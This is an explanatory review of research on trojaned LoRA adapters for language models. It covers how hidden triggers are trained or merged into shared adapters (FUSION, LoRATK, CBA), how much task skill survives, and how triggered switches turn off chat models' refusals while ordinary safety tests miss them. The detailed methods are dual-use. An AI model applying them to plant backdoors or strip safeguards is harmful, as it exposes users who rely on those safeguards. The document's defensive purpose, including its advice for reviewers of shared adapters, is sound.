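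Since both averages are below 0.5, the judges suspected the clean model somewhat more often than the trojaned one. They relied mainly on length and formatting, which were unreliable clues. They also slightly preferred the trojaned models' answers, with quality scores of 0.586 and 0.583 on a similar scale. These results come from only ten questions per model, but the judges were better prepared than most users and knew that one model in each pair was trojaned.

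None of the ten questions contained the trigger. Dong and colleagues had first planned to include triggered answers, but the fake web address made those answers easy to identify. With the address removed, the judges found the triggered answers as fluent as clean ones. A person can therefore recognise a trojan from its content, but only after seeing a triggered answer. A real attacker would presumably choose a less conspicuous link.

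### Does the advertised skill survive?

Dong and colleagues conclude that their attacks preserve an adapter's usefulness, but most of their tests measured general ability. MMLU, their main benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and much of the knowledge it tests comes from the base model. MMLU scores fell by up to 0.04 on the 13-billion-weight models, including those attacked with the plain method and POLISHED. The other tests covered fluency, truthfulness and similarity to reference answers. For the medical adapters, a similarity score measures how close the wording is to a reference answer, not whether the advice is correct.

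*LoRATK*, by Liu and colleagues, criticises the study on these grounds. It also states that POLISHED does not reliably keep both the skill and the trojan, although its main experiments don't include that attack. The closest method it tested is the plain one, which trains adapters from scratch on a mixture of task and trojan data. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting trojans worked more than 99% of the time. The average score on eight commonsense tests was 87.5 with clean adapters and 87.4 with trojaned ones. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the score went from 65.0 to 64.9. On MBPP, however, it fell from 43.7 to 16.9, which any user would notice.

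The size of the training sets probably explains much of this. Each trojan dataset had 500 examples. The commonsense tests share a training set of about 170,000 examples, and MedQA has about 10,000. MBPP's standard training set has only 374 problems, so the trojan examples probably outnumbered the coding ones. The 2024 coding adapter had a much smaller share of triggered examples and kept its score.

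The ordinary examples in the mixture also help preserve the adapter's skill, because it continues to train on the task while it learns the trojan. When Liu and colleagues trained finished commonsense adapters on trojan data alone, the average score fell to 41.3. The drop depended heavily on the trojan. Among adapters that change only Q and V, a trojan meant to make the model refuse requests lowered the average to 3.7, presumably because the model began refusing ordinary questions too. A trojan meant to switch off the model's safety training left the average at 86.2, so a benchmark would have easily exposed the refusal trojan but missed this more dangerous one. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the same training lowered scores by only about one point on average.

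Other recent studies also differ on how much a backdoor interferes with a model's normal performance. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used LoRA to train triggers for useful purposes, such as access control, into models including Gemma 2 9B. The mechanism is the same as a trojan's. The trained behaviour appeared on 97% of triggered inputs on average and almost never otherwise, and scores on general benchmarks changed only marginally. In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that task and attack do tend to interfere during training, especially when the adapter has to perform several tasks. Their own training method reduces this interference, and they report task performance 16.5% better on average than with earlier attacks, which suggests that a skilled attacker can partly overcome the problem.

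An adapter's low rank may also make it harder to trojan. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* finds, in both theory and experiments, that LoRA resists trojans better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to poisoning that aims just to make a model worse. Its resistance to trojans is only relative to full fine-tuning, though, and the success rates above show that it is far from complete.

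Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Dong and colleagues used especially old models, LLaMA and ChatGLM2, but they mention that the plain method was also highly successful on LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3. There is little reason to expect larger models to be safer, since the 7-billion-weight model in the original LLaMA family was harder to trojan than the larger ones.

A benchmark is still worth running, because a low score can reveal a broken adapter or a poorly made trojan. The reviewer should save the full answers as well as the score, and read a sample of the answers to look for brands, links, refusals or changes of tone that don't fit the questions.

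## How a trojan is merged into an existing adapter

An attacker who trains a skill and a trojan together has to repeat the work, with suitable data, for every adapter. Merging avoids most of that work. The attacker trains one adapter that contains only the trojan, downloads other people's clean adapters, and combines the trojan with each of them by arithmetic on the weights. Combining them needs no training and no access to anyone's data, so the same trojan could end up in a medical adapter, a coding assistant and dozens of role-play characters. The subtitle of Liu and colleagues' *LoRATK*, "LoRA Once, Backdoor Everywhere", refers to this reuse.

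### The arithmetic of merging

Suppose a clean adapter adds the correction B₁A₁ to a weight matrix W, and a trojan-only adapter adds B₂A₂. (The constant α/r only rescales each product, so the formulas here leave it out.) The simplest merge adds both corrections:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The layer now produces Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x for an input vector x. If the trojan responds only to its trigger, B₂A₂x is close to zero on ordinary inputs, and the clean adapter works almost as it did before.

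An adapter file holds one B and one A for each target module, so the software has to write the sum as a single pair. It can do this by concatenation, placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂. Multiplying the larger matrices gives exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Concatenation turns two rank-8 adapters into one rank-16 adapter.

Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately keeps the file small but gives a different result:

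½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each original correction now has a quarter of its strength, and there are two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that nobody trained. In a rank-1 example, suppose the clean adapter's row a₁ responds to medical questions and its column b₁ pushes the output towards a medical answer, while the trojan's row a₂ responds to gout and its column b₂ pushes towards a brand name. Adding the rows and columns separately gives (b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂), so every medical question now pushes the output towards the brand name. The trojan now activates without its trigger, and a tester would notice it quickly. At higher ranks the cross terms are more scattered, but they still disturb both behaviours.

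*LoRA Merging with SVD* confirms that cross terms lower performance and that merging the products works better. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* documentation similarly notes that A and B depend strongly on each other, so there are several ways to merge them. The PEFT library offers concatenation and a method that adds the products, then compresses the sum to a chosen rank (Hugging Face, *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*).

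The merging equation in *LoRATK* is ambiguous about whether the merge produces cross terms. It combines the two A matrices, combines the two B matrices and multiplies the results, which produces cross terms if "combine" means ordinary addition. But Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose concatenation to make the merge accurate, so their experiments used B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, which has no cross terms. Their 2024 paper, *LoRA-as-an-Attack*, uses plain plus signs in the same equation and has no such footnote, so its merges probably included cross terms.

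If the two adapters change different modules, the merged file contains both sets of matrices, and none need to be added together. For example, if the clean adapter changes only Q and V and the trojan changes only the feed-forward (FF) layers, each weight matrix in the model receives at most one correction. The two adapters can still interfere when the model runs, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

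People also merge adapters for legitimate reasons, so signs of merging are not evidence of a trojan. *LoRA Soups* describes concatenating adapters to combine skills, such as maths and coding to solve hard maths word problems, and reports an average gain of 43% over earlier model-merging methods on such problems.

### The first merged trojans

In 2024 Liu and colleagues trained two trojan-only adapters and merged each with their clean maths adapter for Llama 2 7B. The first trojan puts "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. It did so in 90% of them after the merge, compared with 92.5% when they trained the trojan in directly. Merging was less effective for the second trojan, which makes answers about Joe Biden negative. It lowered their positivity from 76 to 51, whereas direct training lowered it to 32. Both merged adapters scored within 0.003 of the clean adapter's 0.302 on maths.

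A user can also merge in a trojan by accident. The same researchers combined a trojaned maths adapter with a clean coding adapter, as someone might who wanted both skills. The merged adapter named Amazon in 80% of answers about OpenAI. When the coding adapter carried the trojan instead, the figure was 55%. In both cases the merged adapter beat plain Llama 2 at maths and coding, so the user would have had good reason to keep it.

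### FUSION

A merge can also weaken a trojan, and Dong and colleagues designed FUSION to prevent this. They first train an over-poisoned adapter, in which the trojan is so strong that the adapter may produce the attacker's text even without the trigger. On triggered examples, over-poisoning trains only on the attacker's sentence, whereas ordinary poisoned training uses the whole answer containing it. The researchers then add this adapter to a clean one at full strength, which again gives the sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

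The proposed explanation for why the merged adapter behaves normally on clean inputs is that the clean adapter draws attention away from words that only resemble the trigger, while barely reducing attention to the trigger itself. An attention layer gives each earlier word a score s, then a share of attention proportional to eˢ, with the shares adding up to 100%. Suppose an ordinary prompt has four words, and one of them faintly resembles the trigger. The over-poisoned adapter gives that word a score of 2 and the others 0, so it receives 71% of the attention and may set off the trojan. Adding a clean adapter that raises the other three scores to 2 reduces that word's share to 25%. If the word is instead the real trigger, with a score of 6, its share only falls from 99% to 95%.

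These numbers are invented, and Dong and colleagues offer the idea as an intuition. The idea covers only the attention layers, but their adapters also changed the feed-forward layers.

The results are better supported than the explanation. The researchers merged one trojan with several public derivatives of LLaMA. Guanaco is an adapter for general chat. Vicuna is a fully fine-tuned chat model, so they used the difference between its weights and LLaMA's as the clean "adapter". For Alpaca, another chat model, they used a public adapter of rank 64. The table shows the attack success rate after merging. In every case, 30% of the trojan's training data was poisoned.

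| Merged with | Plain method | POLISHED | FUSION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco, 7B | 0.0% | 38.0% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 1.0% | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| Alpaca, 7B | 0.2% | 71.0% | 99.8% |
| Guanaco, 33B | 26.5% | 69.5% | 99.6% |
| Vicuna, 33B | 38.0% | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Alpaca, 33B | 91.7% | 94.4% | 100% |

(The figures for POLISHED, the attack that rewrites poisoned examples as fluent text, are for the better of its two variants.) Before merging, the plain method could reach nearly 100% at the same level of poisoning. Merging almost eliminated its effect on the 7-billion-weight models, while the over-poisoned trojan remained effective in every case. The over-poisoned trojan had rank 8, so a small trojan can remain effective when merged with a much larger clean adapter.

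FUSION adapters rarely triggered by mistake. In the worst case, they produced the attacker's link in two of 518 ordinary answers (0.39%). A reviewer might have noticed answers that mixed languages, though. When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, Dong and colleagues trained the over-poisoned adapter for longer, and 47% of the merged 33-billion-weight model's ordinary answers then mixed two or more languages, compared with 20% for the base model. They suspect that the longer training made the adapter memorise its multilingual training data, which then conflicted with the weights they merged it into. An adapter that changes language for no apparent reason is worth investigating, even though the cause is usually bad training.

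### Why the feed-forward layers matter

LoRATK instead puts the trojan where the clean adapter is less likely to have changed anything. The idea came from removing parts of trojaned adapters to see which ones the trojan needed.

Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted one kind of module at a time from the trojaned maths adapter. Without the feed-forward part, Amazon appeared in 35% of answers about OpenAI, down from 92.5%. Removing Q or K made almost no difference, while removing V lowered the rate to 75% and removing O lowered it to 82.5%. The trojan about Biden was less concentrated in the feed-forward part. Positivity rose from 32 to 69 without that part, but it also rose to 63 without V and 59 without O.

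In the later experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a trojan-only adapter for Llama 3.1 8B that made answers hostile. The adapter changed five parts of the model: the four attention projections and the feed-forward layers. They then tried every way of removing one to four of these parts from the adapter. The trojan worked on 100% of triggered inputs in all 15 combinations that kept the feed-forward part, including the one that kept only that part, and on 0% in the 15 that removed it.

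This result weakens the attention-based explanation of FUSION, but not the evidence that FUSION works. The experiment shows only where training put the trojan when it could put it anywhere. When Liu and colleagues trained the task and the trojan together in adapters that change only Q and V, the attack success rate was still 100%. A reviewer therefore cannot assume an adapter is safe just because it doesn't change the feed-forward layers.

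The result may not hold for every base model either. On Qwen2.5 14B, a trojan limited to feed-forward layers had an attack success rate of about 1% when merged with adapters that change only attention, but about 98% when the clean adapter also changed the feed-forward layers. Trojans that used only attention modules mostly exceeded 90% on the same model. It is unclear why. By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trojan limited to feed-forward layers survived merging on a smaller Qwen model.

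### How much of the skill survives

Liu and colleagues compared merging with training by evaluating adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on eight common-sense tests, MBPP for coding and MedQA for medical knowledge. Each cell below gives the task score followed by the attack success rate, averaged over several trojans and choices of target modules.

| Method | Common sense | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
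| Clean adapter | 87.5 / – | 43.7 / – | 65.0 / – |
| Task and trojan trained together | 87.4 / 99.7 | 16.9 / 100 | 64.9 / 99.6 |
| Further training of a finished adapter | 41.3 / 99.8 | 10.6 / 99.9 | 23.6 / 99.7 |
| Merge, same modules in both adapters | 85.9 / 55.3 | 18.6 / 96.4 | 60.2 / 84.8 |
| Merge, trojan in all modules | 80.9 / 89.5 | 27.4 / 99.6 | 60.9 / 98.9 |
| Merge, trojan in feed-forward layers only | 84.8 / 95.8 | 34.9 / 99.6 | 62.7 / 98.0 |

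Training a finished adapter further does the most damage, leaving the common-sense score far below the 70.4 that the model reaches with no adapter. Merging in a feed-forward trojan lowers the score by less than three points, so a user would still see a large improvement over the base model and have little reason to suspect anything.

Most of that small loss comes from the one fifth of clean adapters in the test that changed only Q and K, a choice few people make. Their average fell from 86.7 to 75.9, and to 57.6 with a trojan that makes the model refuse requests. Adapters with the other four module choices lost only 0.7 points on average. These are the adapters people actually share, so in practice the trojan reduces common-sense scores less than the table shows.

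On code, however, the score fell from 43.7 to 34.9, a loss of about 44 of the 500 problems in MBPP. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, and someone comparing adapters on a leaderboard would probably choose another one. Adapters that change all four attention projections lost about two points, while those that change only Q and V lost 13. When the trojan required three trigger phrases together instead of any one of them, the average loss was only three points. Programs may be more sensitive than multiple-choice answers because a single wrong character can break them, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

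Merging harmed role-play less. Liu and colleagues merged a feed-forward trojan with an adapter that imitates Sheldon Cooper from *The Big Bang Theory*. The role-play score fell from 26.8 to 26.2, and the trojan worked 96% of the time.

Merging often destroyed the trojan if the trojan-only adapter had learned to give the same reply every time. One such trojan worked on 0.6% of triggered inputs after a merge between adapters with the same modules, compared with 28% when its training examples had varied wording. Dong and colleagues found the opposite for trojans trained directly into an adapter, where a fixed opening made the attacker's sentence easier to learn. A reviewer who searches many answers for one repeated sentence may therefore miss a merged trojan.

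Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small gaps between methods mean little. They report low false trigger rates, 4.2% for the hostile trojan and 3.6% for the refusing one, measured on inputs that contained part of the trigger. These rates measure how precisely the trojan responds to its trigger, not how often its behaviour would appear in ordinary use.

### The dispute over FUSION

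Liu and colleagues argue that FUSION cannot reliably preserve both the skill and the trojan, which would make LoRATK the only practical way to spread one trojan across many adapters. Their objection is fair in that the original tests of FUSION do not show whether a specialist adapter would keep its skill. Dong and colleagues describe the data for their over-poisoned adapter as unrelated to the clean adapter's task, but it consisted of general instructions and answers. They merged that adapter with Guanaco and Vicuna, which are general chat models, and their benchmarks focused on general ability.

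The transfer results above concern a chat model that inserts a phishing link into its answers, and the attack on tool-using agents was a separate case study. Liu and colleagues' objection that the FUSION study is limited to trojans that disrupt tool use is therefore weaker than the previous one.

The comparison in *LoRATK* also has a problem, because it seems to test only FUSION's merging step ("trojan in all modules" in the table above), without the over-poisoned training that is supposed to make it work. In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues explain that FUSION uses an over-poisoned adapter. But they describe the method in their own comparison only as training a trojan-only adapter that changes every module and merging it with a clean one. For clean adapters that also change every module, the FUSION scores match those for the simple same-module merge to the second decimal.

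Most of the drop in this version's average common-sense score, to 80.9, comes from the same unpopular Q-and-K adapters, one group of which fell to 11.1. Liu and colleagues call the drop unacceptable, but the average for the other four module choices is 86.2, compared with 87.1 for the feed-forward trojan. With those four, LoRATK's remaining advantage is mainly in attack success, at 96% compared with 87%.

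On Mistral 7B the ranking reverses for task scores:

| Test on Mistral 7B | Clean adapter | "FUSION" merge | Feed-forward merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 86.2 / – | 85.4 / 68.6 | 80.5 / 82.4 |
| Code | 34.3 / – | 29.1 / 99.6 | 14.5 / 98.9 |
| Medicine | 60.0 / – | 56.8 / 97.9 | 42.2 / 99.0 |

The "FUSION" merge preserved more of the skill on all three tests, and its trojan worked about as often on code and medicine. The attacker had to choose between a better skill and a stronger trojan only with the common-sense adapters. Liu and colleagues report this and say their method may be sensitive to the model family. A second version of LoRATK narrowed the gap, but it still scored lower than "FUSION" on code and medicine when each triggered input contained a single trigger phrase.

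They also compared this second version with "FUSION" on Qwen2.5 14B. Both summary tables are captioned as MBPP results, but the detailed results in the appendix show that one is for MedQA. On MedQA the methods nearly tied, with LoRATK at 71.46 and "FUSION" at 71.48. On MBPP, LoRATK scored much higher, at 53.1 to 38.1.

These results do not settle which merging method is better. A reviewer does not need to know, because an attacker can try several merges for the same adapter, benchmark each and publish the best one. Reviewers benefit more from knowing that a good merge exists for many combinations of adapter and base model, and that coding adapters are harder to trojan this way without visible damage.

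### CBA

Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack (CBA) replaces the fixed sum with a merge that treats each part of the adapter differently. Chen and colleagues designed it for an attacker who has only a public adapter's weights and description. The attacker uses a language model to generate inputs that suit the adapter's task, then runs the adapter on them to get answers. The resulting small dataset replaces the missing training data. The attacker uses this dataset to train an over-poisoned adapter on top of the clean one, so that the two are compatible.

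The merge works on units. A unit is one of the r numbers that A passes to B in each target module, so it corresponds to one row of A and one column of B. A rank-16 adapter that changes Q and V in 32 layers has 16 × 2 × 32 = 1,024 of them. Chen and colleagues rescale each unit of the clean adapter in turn and measure how much the model's output changes on the advertised task. A large change means that the task depends on that unit. The merged unit is then a weighted mixture:

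merged unit = k × clean unit + (1 − k) × trojaned unit

The weight k is larger for units that matter more to the task, so most of the trojan goes into parts of the adapter that the task hardly uses. The attacker can also make the trojan stronger or stealthier by changing the weights, without retraining it.

Chen and colleagues compared CBA with their own adaptation of FUSION and with plain averaging, which gives every unit the same weight. The averaging figures below use the highest trojan share they tried. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the false trigger rate.

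| Adapter | FUSION-style | Plain averaging | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 55% / 20% | 83% / 9% | 82% / 7% |
| General chatbot | 64% / 39% | 80% / 42% | 78% / 35% |
| Personal-data masker | 31% / 3% | 77% / 32% | 77% / 18% |
| Medical adviser | 21% / 9% | 68% / 40% | 67% / 34% |

With CBA, task performance rose slightly for the classifier (from 0.931 to 0.954) and the masker, and fell slightly for the other two.

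In their abstract for the NDSS security conference, Chen, Sun and colleagues say that CBA achieves high attack success on six adapters and reduces false triggers by 50% to 70% compared with earlier methods. They compared it with earlier methods on only the four adapters in the table. Compared with further training of the finished adapter, CBA reduced false triggers by 55%, 56%, 70% and, for the medical adviser, 44%, which is below the claimed range. For the other two adapters, which write Russian satirical news and database queries, they compared CBA only with its own over-poisoned stage. Merging reduced the false trigger rate from 72% to 14% and from 64% to 26%, and the trojans still worked about 94% of the time.

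In Chen and colleagues' tests, FUSION had fewer false triggers than CBA on the masker and the medical adviser, but its trojans rarely worked on them. Dong and colleagues report much higher success rates for FUSION, from 80% to 100%. Both results could be right for their own settings, because the two studies used different adapters, triggers and training data, and Chen and colleagues had only small generated datasets to train on.

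Compared with plain averaging, the careful choice of units nearly halved false triggers for the masker but lowered them by only three to seven percentage points for the other three adapters. A much simpler merge therefore gives an attacker most of the benefit. CBA is also less stealthy than its relative improvement suggests. With a false trigger rate of 34%, the medical adviser might get past an automatic scan of its weights but not past an attentive reader.

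### Signs of a merge in the file

Merging a feed-forward trojan with an adapter that changes only Q and V gives an adapter that changes Q, V and the feed-forward layers. People rarely make such an adapter on purpose. Liu and colleagues counted the module combinations in adapters shared for four base models by May 2025. For Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, 558 adapters changed all four attention projections and the feed-forward layers, 138 changed Q and V, 48 changed Q, K and V, and 45 changed the four attention projections. These four combinations account for 789 of the 796 adapters. For Llama 2 7B, Q and V was by far the most common combination, with 1,299 adapters.

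Fewer than ten clean adapters for a typical base model use the combination of Q, V and feed-forward layers, so a hub could flag rare combinations with very few false alarms. A reviewer can run the same check in a minute by reading the module names in the weight file. The counts are from 2025 and differ between base models, so a filter would need a fresh count for each model. A rare combination is a reason to test an adapter more thoroughly, but it doesn't prove that the adapter has a trojan.

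Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat this check, so a common combination should not reassure anyone.

When the clean original is public, a reviewer can do a stronger check by comparing the merged adapter with it. If the trojan sits in modules that the original left alone, the other matrices should match the original's, apart from a possible constant factor. If both adapters change the same modules, the reviewer can multiply B and A in each file, include the α/r scaling, and subtract one product from the other. For an unmodified copy, the difference is zero, up to rounding error. If the trojan was merged by a simple sum, the difference is the weight change that someone added. The reviewer must know which original to compare, and the difference does not show what the addition does. But it can expose a false claim that an adapter is just a re-upload or a format conversion, and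 the reviewer can load the difference as a separate adapter and test it.

### Can merging remove a trojan?

Merging can weaken a trojan, so a cautious user might mix a doubtful adapter with a clean one before using it, but whether this works depends on how the attacker trained the trojan. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this dilution as a known effect, and the plain method's collapse on Guanaco and Vicuna is an example. The same merge that reduced a plain trojan to 0% left an over-poisoned one at 98%.

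A clean adapter trained specifically to counter the trojan does somewhat better. In 2024 Liu and colleagues assumed the defender already knew the trigger and trained an adapter on harmless answers to prompts containing it. Merging this adapter with the trojaned maths adapter reduced mentions of Amazon from 92.5% to 75% and raised positivity about Biden from 32 to 48. Doubling the training data helped more but removed neither trojan. The maths score stayed above the base model's. But a defender who knows the trigger could simply reject the trojaned adapter.

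For defenders without that knowledge, Liu and colleagues tried merging in a general "safety" adapter that other researchers had designed to reduce toxic output. This lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 90.6% with the medical adapters and to 98.5% with the coding ones. Most of the improvement was against the trojan that made answers hostile, which is close to what the safety adapter was meant to prevent. The adapter did much less against trojans that make the model refuse requests or switch off its safety training.

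## Hidden switches that turn off a chat model's refusals

Several of the experiments above included a trojan that switches off a model's safety training. When the trigger appears, the model answers a request it should have refused, without inserting a brand name or link.

### What safety training adds

A language model that has only learned to predict text will usually try to continue a harmful request like any other. Developers therefore train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The resulting chat model helps with ordinary requests but refuses to help with things such as fraud or violence.

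A chat model's refusals are learned behavior, stored in the same weight matrices as its other abilities rather than in a separate filter. An adapter adds its changes to those matrices, so the model may stop refusing once the adapter is loaded, even though the base model's file is unchanged and its hash still matches.

Removing refusals with a LoRA adapter is cheap. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* describes adapters that removed most refusals from chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, while the models kept their general abilities. According to Promptfoo's vulnerability database, the study's cost for the largest model was under $200 on a single GPU, and that model then refused only about 1% of requests in two sets of harmful requests.

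### Accidental loss, open removal and hidden switches

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals. *Jailbreak to Protect*, an ICML 2026 paper, treats this as a risk for any company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data.

The loss of refusals varies widely. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, adapters trained on 5,000 harmless examples raised a small Llama chat model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. A small Qwen chat model's rate was 99% after the same training.

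*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) tried to remove trojans from five chat models with trojaned adapters loaded by fine-tuning them on clean data, and had much worse results with some models than others. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 86% of harmful requests with the trigger and 3% without it. Afterwards it answered 52% with or without it. The trigger no longer made a difference, but only because the model had lost about half of its refusals. With Vicuna, the same treatment brought both rates down to about 2%.

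Open removal of refusals is deliberate and applies to every input. The maker may advertise it, often with the word "uncensored", or may leave it off the model card. A small share of harmful examples in the training data can be enough to cause it. In the survey, adding some to the 5,000 harmless examples lowered the two models' refusal rates to between 4% and 6%.

A model with a hidden switch in its adapter refuses normally until the trigger appears. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) tests a defence against five such attacks, which differ mainly in their triggers. One is triggered when several phrases appear together, another by any one of several phrases, and a third by a statement of the year. That last trigger could easily appear in a real application, since many operators put the date in the system prompt.

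### What an ordinary safety test can see

An ordinary safety test sends the model a list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. AdvBench, a common choice, has 520 such requests. The table compares refusal rates before and after each change. The Qwen figures come from the fine-tuning survey. The Llama figures come from *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested two older trojans for comparison with its own. For the trojaned models, the refusal rate here is 100% minus the share of requests that counted as successful attacks.

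| Change to the chat model | Base model | After the change, no trigger | After the change, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on ten harmless examples | 100% | 22% | no trigger exists |
| Qwen3 4B, adapter trained partly on harmful answers | 100% | 6% | no trigger exists |
| Qwen3 4B, adapter with a hidden switch | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hidden switch, plain method | 100% | 97% | 5% |
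| Llama 3.1 8B, hidden switch, long trigger | 100% | 99% | 3% |

The test requests contain no trigger, so the test only measures the middle column. It would detect the first two changes immediately, but all three trojaned models would score well.

The ten-example row comes from full fine-tuning with a procedure meant to weaken refusals. It shows how much damage harmless data can do, but a typical accident would probably weaken refusals less. The base figure for Qwen's hidden switch comes from separate tests in the survey, in which the model refused every harmful request.

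Testing with more requests helps only a little. The better hidden of the two Llama trojans answered 3 of 208 harmful requests (1.4%) without its trigger. At that rate, a test with 100 requests would find one or two failures to refuse on average, and about one test in four would find none. A reviewer who did see one or two would have little reason to suspect a trojan, because clean chat models also occasionally answer harmful requests.

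In Obidov and Guo's tests, five chat models with trojaned adapters answered 86% to 88% of harmful requests with the trigger. Without it, they answered from 3% (Llama 3) to 25% (a DeepSeek model). Obidov and Guo attribute the high DeepSeek figure to weak safety training in the model itself, although their comparison does not include the model without an adapter. A reviewer can check this for a particular adapter by sending the same requests to the base model alone. If the model refuses fewer of them with the adapter loaded, the adapter is responsible.

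A drop in refusals does not show whether the maker intended it, but a public service should not use the adapter as it stands in either case. If refusals hold steady, the reviewer has ruled out accidental loss and open removal for the kinds of request tested, but has learned almost nothing about a hidden switch. The test should also use the same combination of adapters as the finished service, because adapters that are harmless alone can be harmful together.

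### JailbreakLoRA

Wei and colleagues built JailbreakLoRA to combine several useful skills with a switch that turns off refusals, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

Training is difficult because one small set of weights has to serve unrelated goals. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. If the error is much larger on the harmful examples than on, say, the reasoning examples, the harmful examples dominate the adjustments and the reasoning skill suffers. If the goals require opposite changes to the same weights, the changes partly cancel out and the adapter learns neither goal well.

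JailbreakLoRA addresses both problems. It gives less weight to goals on which the model's predictions are more uncertain, so that no single goal dominates. It also finds adjustments that work against each other and removes the conflicting part. Wei and colleagues also train the adapter so that the model begins its answer with words of agreement when the trigger appears. As the answer grows, the model relies more on what it has already written and less on the original request, so once it has started by agreeing, it tends to continue that way.

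Seminar slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology by 满 (2026), *基于大模型微调的后门攻击* ("Backdoor attacks based on fine-tuning large models"), summarise experiments by Wei and colleagues on three chat models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and ChatGLM 6B. They tested the attack on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the adapter's useful skills on MMLU and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The adapter did well at both the attack and the useful skills, though the two remedies sometimes interfered with each other. The triggered answers were harmful in substance and did not merely begin with agreement. A real recommendation system picked the adapter more often than those made with other attacks, which suggests that its useful skills would help it spread.

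Wei and colleagues report an attack success rate 16.0% higher than that of the best earlier LoRA attacks, along with the 16.5% gain in task performance mentioned earlier. Their 2025 workshop version reported gains of 10% in attack success and 20% in task performance. These figures compare the attack with other attacks. They don't measure how often the model refuses when the trigger is absent, which determines whether the switch is hidden.

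Zhang and colleagues reproduced JailbreakLoRA on Llama 3.1 8B and tested each remedy separately. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Version | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0% |
| JailbreakLoRA, balancing the goals | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| JailbreakLoRA, removing conflicts | 42.3% | 53.4% |

Neither version worked as a hidden switch, because both removed refusals whether or not the trigger was present. An ordinary safety test would have exposed them within a few requests. The version that balances the goals also answered many requests without the trigger on a newer Qwen model.

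The reproduction may not be fair to JailbreakLoRA. As described, the full method also trains the adapter not to open with agreement when the trigger is absent, which should help preserve ordinary refusals. Zhang and colleagues followed the original configuration but used a different Llama model and made some adaptations, which might explain the difference. Still, the two older trojans in their comparison stayed well hidden on the same model, as did their own attack. The danger of hidden switches therefore doesn't depend on whether JailbreakLoRA works as described, and a high attack success rate alone is not evidence that a switch is hidden.

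### Repeating LoRATK on a newer model

The same question applies to LoRATK, which merges a feed-forward trojan into a clean adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, from May 2026, repeats the attack on Qwen3 4B with a trojan meant to remove refusals. The experimenters tried two types of trigger, one made of several parts that must appear together and one with several alternatives, any of which is enough alone. Each test used 99 harmful requests.

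| Trigger type | Refusals before merging | Refusals after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Several parts together | 98 of 99 | 9 of 99 |
| Independent alternatives | 97 of 99 | 10 of 99 |

Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 73.4% to 72.5% and 72.4%, a drop too small for a user to notice.

The survey does not specify whether the 99 requests contained the trigger, but they probably did. Before merging, when no trojan was present, the refusal rate differed slightly between the two trigger types. If both tests had used the same 99 requests without a trigger, the rates should have matched, apart from any randomness in how the model generates text. The requests come from BackdoorLLM, a public collection of trojan tests. Obidov and Guo used the same collection, and their totals work out at 99 triggered and 99 clean requests for each attack, so the survey's 99 could be either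 set.

If the requests contained the trigger, the result shows that the merged trojan works on a newer model with strong refusals. It doesn't show that the trojan is hidden, because the survey gives no refusal rate without the trigger, and an adapter that always removed refusals would have produced the same numbers. If the requests had no trigger, the merged adapter removes refusals openly, and an ordinary safety test would catch it. The survey correctly concludes that users cannot detect the trojan from task performance alone, but they could also run a safety test, and the survey doesn't report how the adapter would do on one.

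The survey's results for Llama 3.2 3B are harder to interpret. The attack success rate was 95% to 96%, but the model refused at most 2 of the 99 requests before the merge, so there were almost no refusals to remove. The survey attributes this to weak safety training, but the same model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests in the survey's other tests. Different requests or a different way of running the model might explain the gap. Until it is explained, the Llama figures are not evidence for or against the attack.

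The survey counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. This is quick but crude, since any answer without one counts as compliance, even if it is nonsense.

### Does a hidden switch add any risk?

A person who wants answers to harmful requests doesn't need a trojan. They can download an openly uncensored model, or make one for less than $200, and run it at home. One could therefore argue that hidden switches add no harm beyond what open models already make possible.

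This argument is correct for people who control the model they use. Someone who has deliberately installed an uncensored model gains nothing from a hidden switch. The argument also holds for users who never make harmful requests, since the switch only affects requests the model would otherwise have refused.

In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies of how to undo safety training, which mostly treated LoRA as a cheaper way for an attacker to do it. When adapters are shared, the victim is someone who installs one to improve a model's coding or maths and doesn't want to lose the safeguards they depend on.

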